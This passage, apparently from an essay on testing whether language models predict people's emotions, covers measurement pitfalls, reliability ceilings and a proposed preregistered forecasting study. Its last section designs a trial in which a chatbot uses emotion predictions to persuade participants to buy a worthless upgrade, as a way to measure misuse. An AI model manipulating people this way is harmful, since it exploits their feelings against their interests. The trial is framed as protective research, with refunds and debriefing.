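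Content filters also stopped Gemini 2.5 Flash from rating 88 of the pictures in Nowicki and colleagues' three collections, and GPT-4.1 from rating 34. The blocked pictures were probably among the most intense, so these two models were tested on a slightly different set from the others. The newer commercial models rated every picture.

Test questions may also be in a model's training text. The full question lists for three of the five emotional intelligence tests are online. Memorisation is unlikely to explain all of the models' success, because they did best on the regulation test, whose questions are under copyright. Elyoseph and colleagues checked for memorised answers by writing five new scenarios, on which ChatGPT scored 24 out of 25. Testing models on events that have not happened yet is safer still, because nobody can have written about how those events turned out.

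Small changes in wording can turn a question into a different one. People taking the emotional awareness scale imagine how "you" would feel, but Elyoseph and colleagues replaced "you" with "human" for ChatGPT. The French participants therefore described their own likely feelings, while ChatGPT described those of a person in general. Predicting how most people would feel is also different from predicting how a particular person will feel. A researcher who tries several questions and reports only the best result will overstate a model's accuracy.

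Finally, a story can reveal the emotion the model is supposed to predict, as many in *CAREBench* did. Schlegel and colleagues had GPT-4 write new test questions, and in one, Chris "felt a wave of contentment" as he looked at artwork he had spent weeks perfecting. A model could infer the intended emotion from "contentment" without considering the artwork. Deleting such words helps, but it is better to use only what people wrote before the event, because they had no reaction to describe yet.

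### How high could a perfect forecaster score?

The reliability ceiling depends on how much random error people's reports contain. Suppose each report *e* is the person's true feeling *t* plus an unrelated error. The reliability of the reports is the share of their variance that comes from true feelings:

reliability = Var(*t*) / Var(*e*)

A perfect forecaster predicts *t* for everyone, so the highest correlation a forecaster's predictions can have with *e* is the correlation between *t* and *e*, which is the square root of the reliability.

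For example, suppose students' reports have a variance of 4 on a nine-point scale, of which 3 comes from their feelings and 1 from error. The reliability is 3/4, or .75, so the highest possible correlation is √.75, or about .87. The lowest possible root-mean-square error is 1 point. A correlation of .70 would look mediocre, but it is about 80% of the maximum.

Researchers can estimate reliability by asking the same question twice, a short time apart, and correlating the answers. The estimate will be too high if people repeat a first answer they remember, and too low if their feelings have changed. Averaging the two answers also raises the ceiling. In the example, averaging would halve the error variance to 0.5, raising the reliability to 3/3.5 (about .86) and the ceiling to about .93.

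Random error alone does not explain why people's own forecasts correlate at only .28, on average, with their later reports. Even if half the variance in those reports were random error, the highest possible correlation would be .71, and correcting for that error would raise .28 to only about .40 (.28/.71). That would still leave plenty of room for a better forecaster.

The ceiling may be lower for some feelings than for others. Nowicki and colleagues found that models' ratings correlated with viewers' ratings at more than .84 on average for valence, but only .44 to .52 for arousal. Models may be worse at judging arousal, or viewers may rate it less consistently. Researchers can check which is true by splitting the viewers into two random groups and comparing the groups' average ratings. If the groups agree closely with each other but not with the model, the model's errors explain the low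 correlation.

Measurement error also limits emotional intelligence tests. In Schlegel and colleagues' samples, a standard estimate of reliability ranged from .41 to .76 for the original tests. At .41, we would expect people's scores to correlate at no more than about .64 with anything else, including how well they forecast their own feelings. Low reliability matters less when comparing the average scores of models and people, because random errors largely cancel out in an average.

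### Tests that confirm their own assumptions

The answer options in a test can partly determine its result. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) describes software that in 2005 rated the Mona Lisa's expression as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. These figures add up to 100%, which leaves no share for the amusement, or lack of any particular emotion, that a viewer might see in her face.

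In a broader criticism published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and her colleagues reviewed machine learning research from both sides of a long dispute. One side holds that emotions are built into the brain and have the same facial expressions in every culture. The other, which Barrett helped found, holds that the brain constructs each emotion to suit the moment, using context and past experience.

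According to InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), Barrett and her colleagues concluded that the models had only reproduced the assumptions and examples that researchers built into them, so the research could not settle the dispute. For example, a program trained on faces with six emotion labels will sort new faces into the same six groups, whether or not emotions divide that way. Real expressions don't fit such groups neatly, since angry people in Western studies scowl only about 35% of the time.

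*Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* (2025) shows how this can happen. It reanalyses data from a 2020 brain study that had supported the idea of distinct types of emotion. The original researchers had averaged ratings across people and looked for the same number of clusters in every participant's brain activity. Both choices make it harder to find differences between individuals, and the reanalysis concludes that choices like these substantially affected the results. It also cites earlier work in which a program grouped the ratings without preset categories and did not find the 27 emotions previously reported. But the reanalysis also relies on assumptions, because it starts from Barrett's side of the dispute.

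Studies of language models can be circular in the same way. If researchers use appraisal theory both to write a story and to choose the correct answer, a model that has learned the theory will do well even if real people would react differently. Barrett and her colleagues recommend testing rival theories on the same varied data and considering voice, words and context. To test predictions of feelings, researchers could ask people to rate named emotions, valence and arousal, and to describe their feelings in their own words. A model that was more accurate on only one of these measures might just suit that measure.

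Adding voice and facial expressions may not make the answer clearer. In *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing* (2026), separate models judged the same utterances from the text, the sound or the speaker's face. All three agreed on the emotion for only 4.18% of the utterances, and each chose a different one for 54%. Some of this disagreement may reflect how the models were trained, but someone still has to decide which answer to accept, and the speaker's own report provides a way to do that.

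### A test with real events

A fairer test would follow people who are waiting for an event such as an exam or medical result, a house move or the first week of a new job. It would need several kinds of event, because one exam might be unusually easy for everyone. Participants would also choose some events themselves, since many important events are private.

Before an event, each person would describe it, including what they hope for and what else is happening in their life. They would then predict how they would feel about each likely outcome, such as each possible grade on an exam, so that a wrong guess about the grade doesn't count as a wrong guess about the feeling. The model would receive the same description and predict the person's feelings about the same outcomes.

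The researchers would choose the model, the prompt and the scoring rules in advance and publish them. The rules would cover refusals, for example by using the group average in place of the missing forecast. An outside organisation would keep every forecast sealed until the final reports were in. Participants would not see the model's forecast, because it might change how they felt or what they did.

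The questions asked before and after the event must match, because the dispute over the impact bias showed how much a mismatch can matter. If the first question is "How happy will you feel about your grade on Thursday evening?", researchers should ask on Thursday evening, "How happy do you feel about your grade?" They would use separate pairs of questions to measure general mood and how often people think about the event.

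Participants would report their feelings on the day of the event, a week later and three months later. Each time, some would answer again after an hour so researchers could estimate the reliability ceiling. Another group would report their feelings without having made a forecast. If their reports differed from everyone else's, forecasting might be changing how people feel or how they answer.

The model's forecasts would then compete with four others.

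| Rival forecast | How to obtain it | What it would mean if the model were more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own | Ask before the event | The model predicts people's feelings better than they do |
| The person's own, corrected for bias | Adjust it using the errors of earlier participants | The model does more than correct a common mistake |
| A close friend's | Give the friend the same description and questions | The model does better than someone who knows the person |
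| The group average | Average earlier participants' reports about the same kind of event | The model can tell people or situations apart |

One way to correct a forecast is

corrected forecast = average report + *b* × (own forecast − average forecast)

Correcting a person's forecast takes simple arithmetic and no other information about the person. The two averages and the number *b* come from earlier participants, and *b* sets how much weight the person's forecast gets. In the exam study by Levine and colleagues, disappointed students forecast an average happiness of 4.42 and reported 6.36. If *b* were 0.3, the corrected forecast for a student who had forecast 3 would be 6.36 + 0.3 × (3 − 4.42), or about 5.9.

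Researchers should also test a combination of the person's forecast and the model's. If the combination is more accurate than either forecast alone, the model is useful even if its own forecast is less accurate than the person's.

The main score could be the mean squared error, which is also used in the formula for comparing a model with people's own forecasts. Bias and correlation would show what kind of mistakes each forecaster makes. Researchers should calculate all three separately for each kind of event, because a forecaster could otherwise get a high correlation just by knowing that some kinds of event feel better than others. They should also report the errors for people whose reactions were far from the average.

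The study would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two forecasters at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about

*n* = (2.8 × *s* / *d*)²

participants. Here *d* is the average difference between the forecasters' squared errors, and *s* is the standard deviation of that difference from person to person. In the study by Lench and colleagues, students' forecasts of how strongly they would feel about their grade had a root-mean-square error of 2.30. Reducing the mean squared error by 1 would lower this to about 2.07. If *s* were 6, detecting that improvement would take about 280 people, and detecting one half as large would take about 1,130.

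### Benefit and misuse need their own trials

An accurate forecast can still lead to a bad decision, so researchers would have to test separately whether forecasts benefit the people who see them. They could recruit people facing a real choice, such as whether to accept a job in another city, and randomly assign them to three groups. The first would see the model's forecasts of their own reactions, the second would see average reactions to similar choices, and the third would spend the same time thinking about the decision on their own. Comparing the first two groups would show whether personal forecasts add anything to general information.

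Six months later, everyone would report how they felt and whether they would make the same choice again. The researchers should also ask about money, health and relationships, because someone can be content with a decision that has harmed them. To check for dependence, they could ask participants to make another decision without the model and see whether those who had used it felt less able to choose.

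A trial of misuse would test whether accurate predictions make people easier to manipulate. A chatbot could try to persuade participants to spend part of their study payment on a worthless upgrade. In one group, the chatbot would receive predictions of how each participant would react to different messages. In a second, it would receive predictions about someone else, and in a third, none. Its other instructions would be identical. If it sold more upgrades with predictions about the participant than with predictions about a stranger, the likely reason would be the accuracy of the predictions. The researchers would refund everyone afterwards and explain what had happened.

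Researchers should report how much the most susceptible participants spent, as well as the average. Repeating both trials with a more accurate model would show whether better predictions do more to help people or to exploit them.
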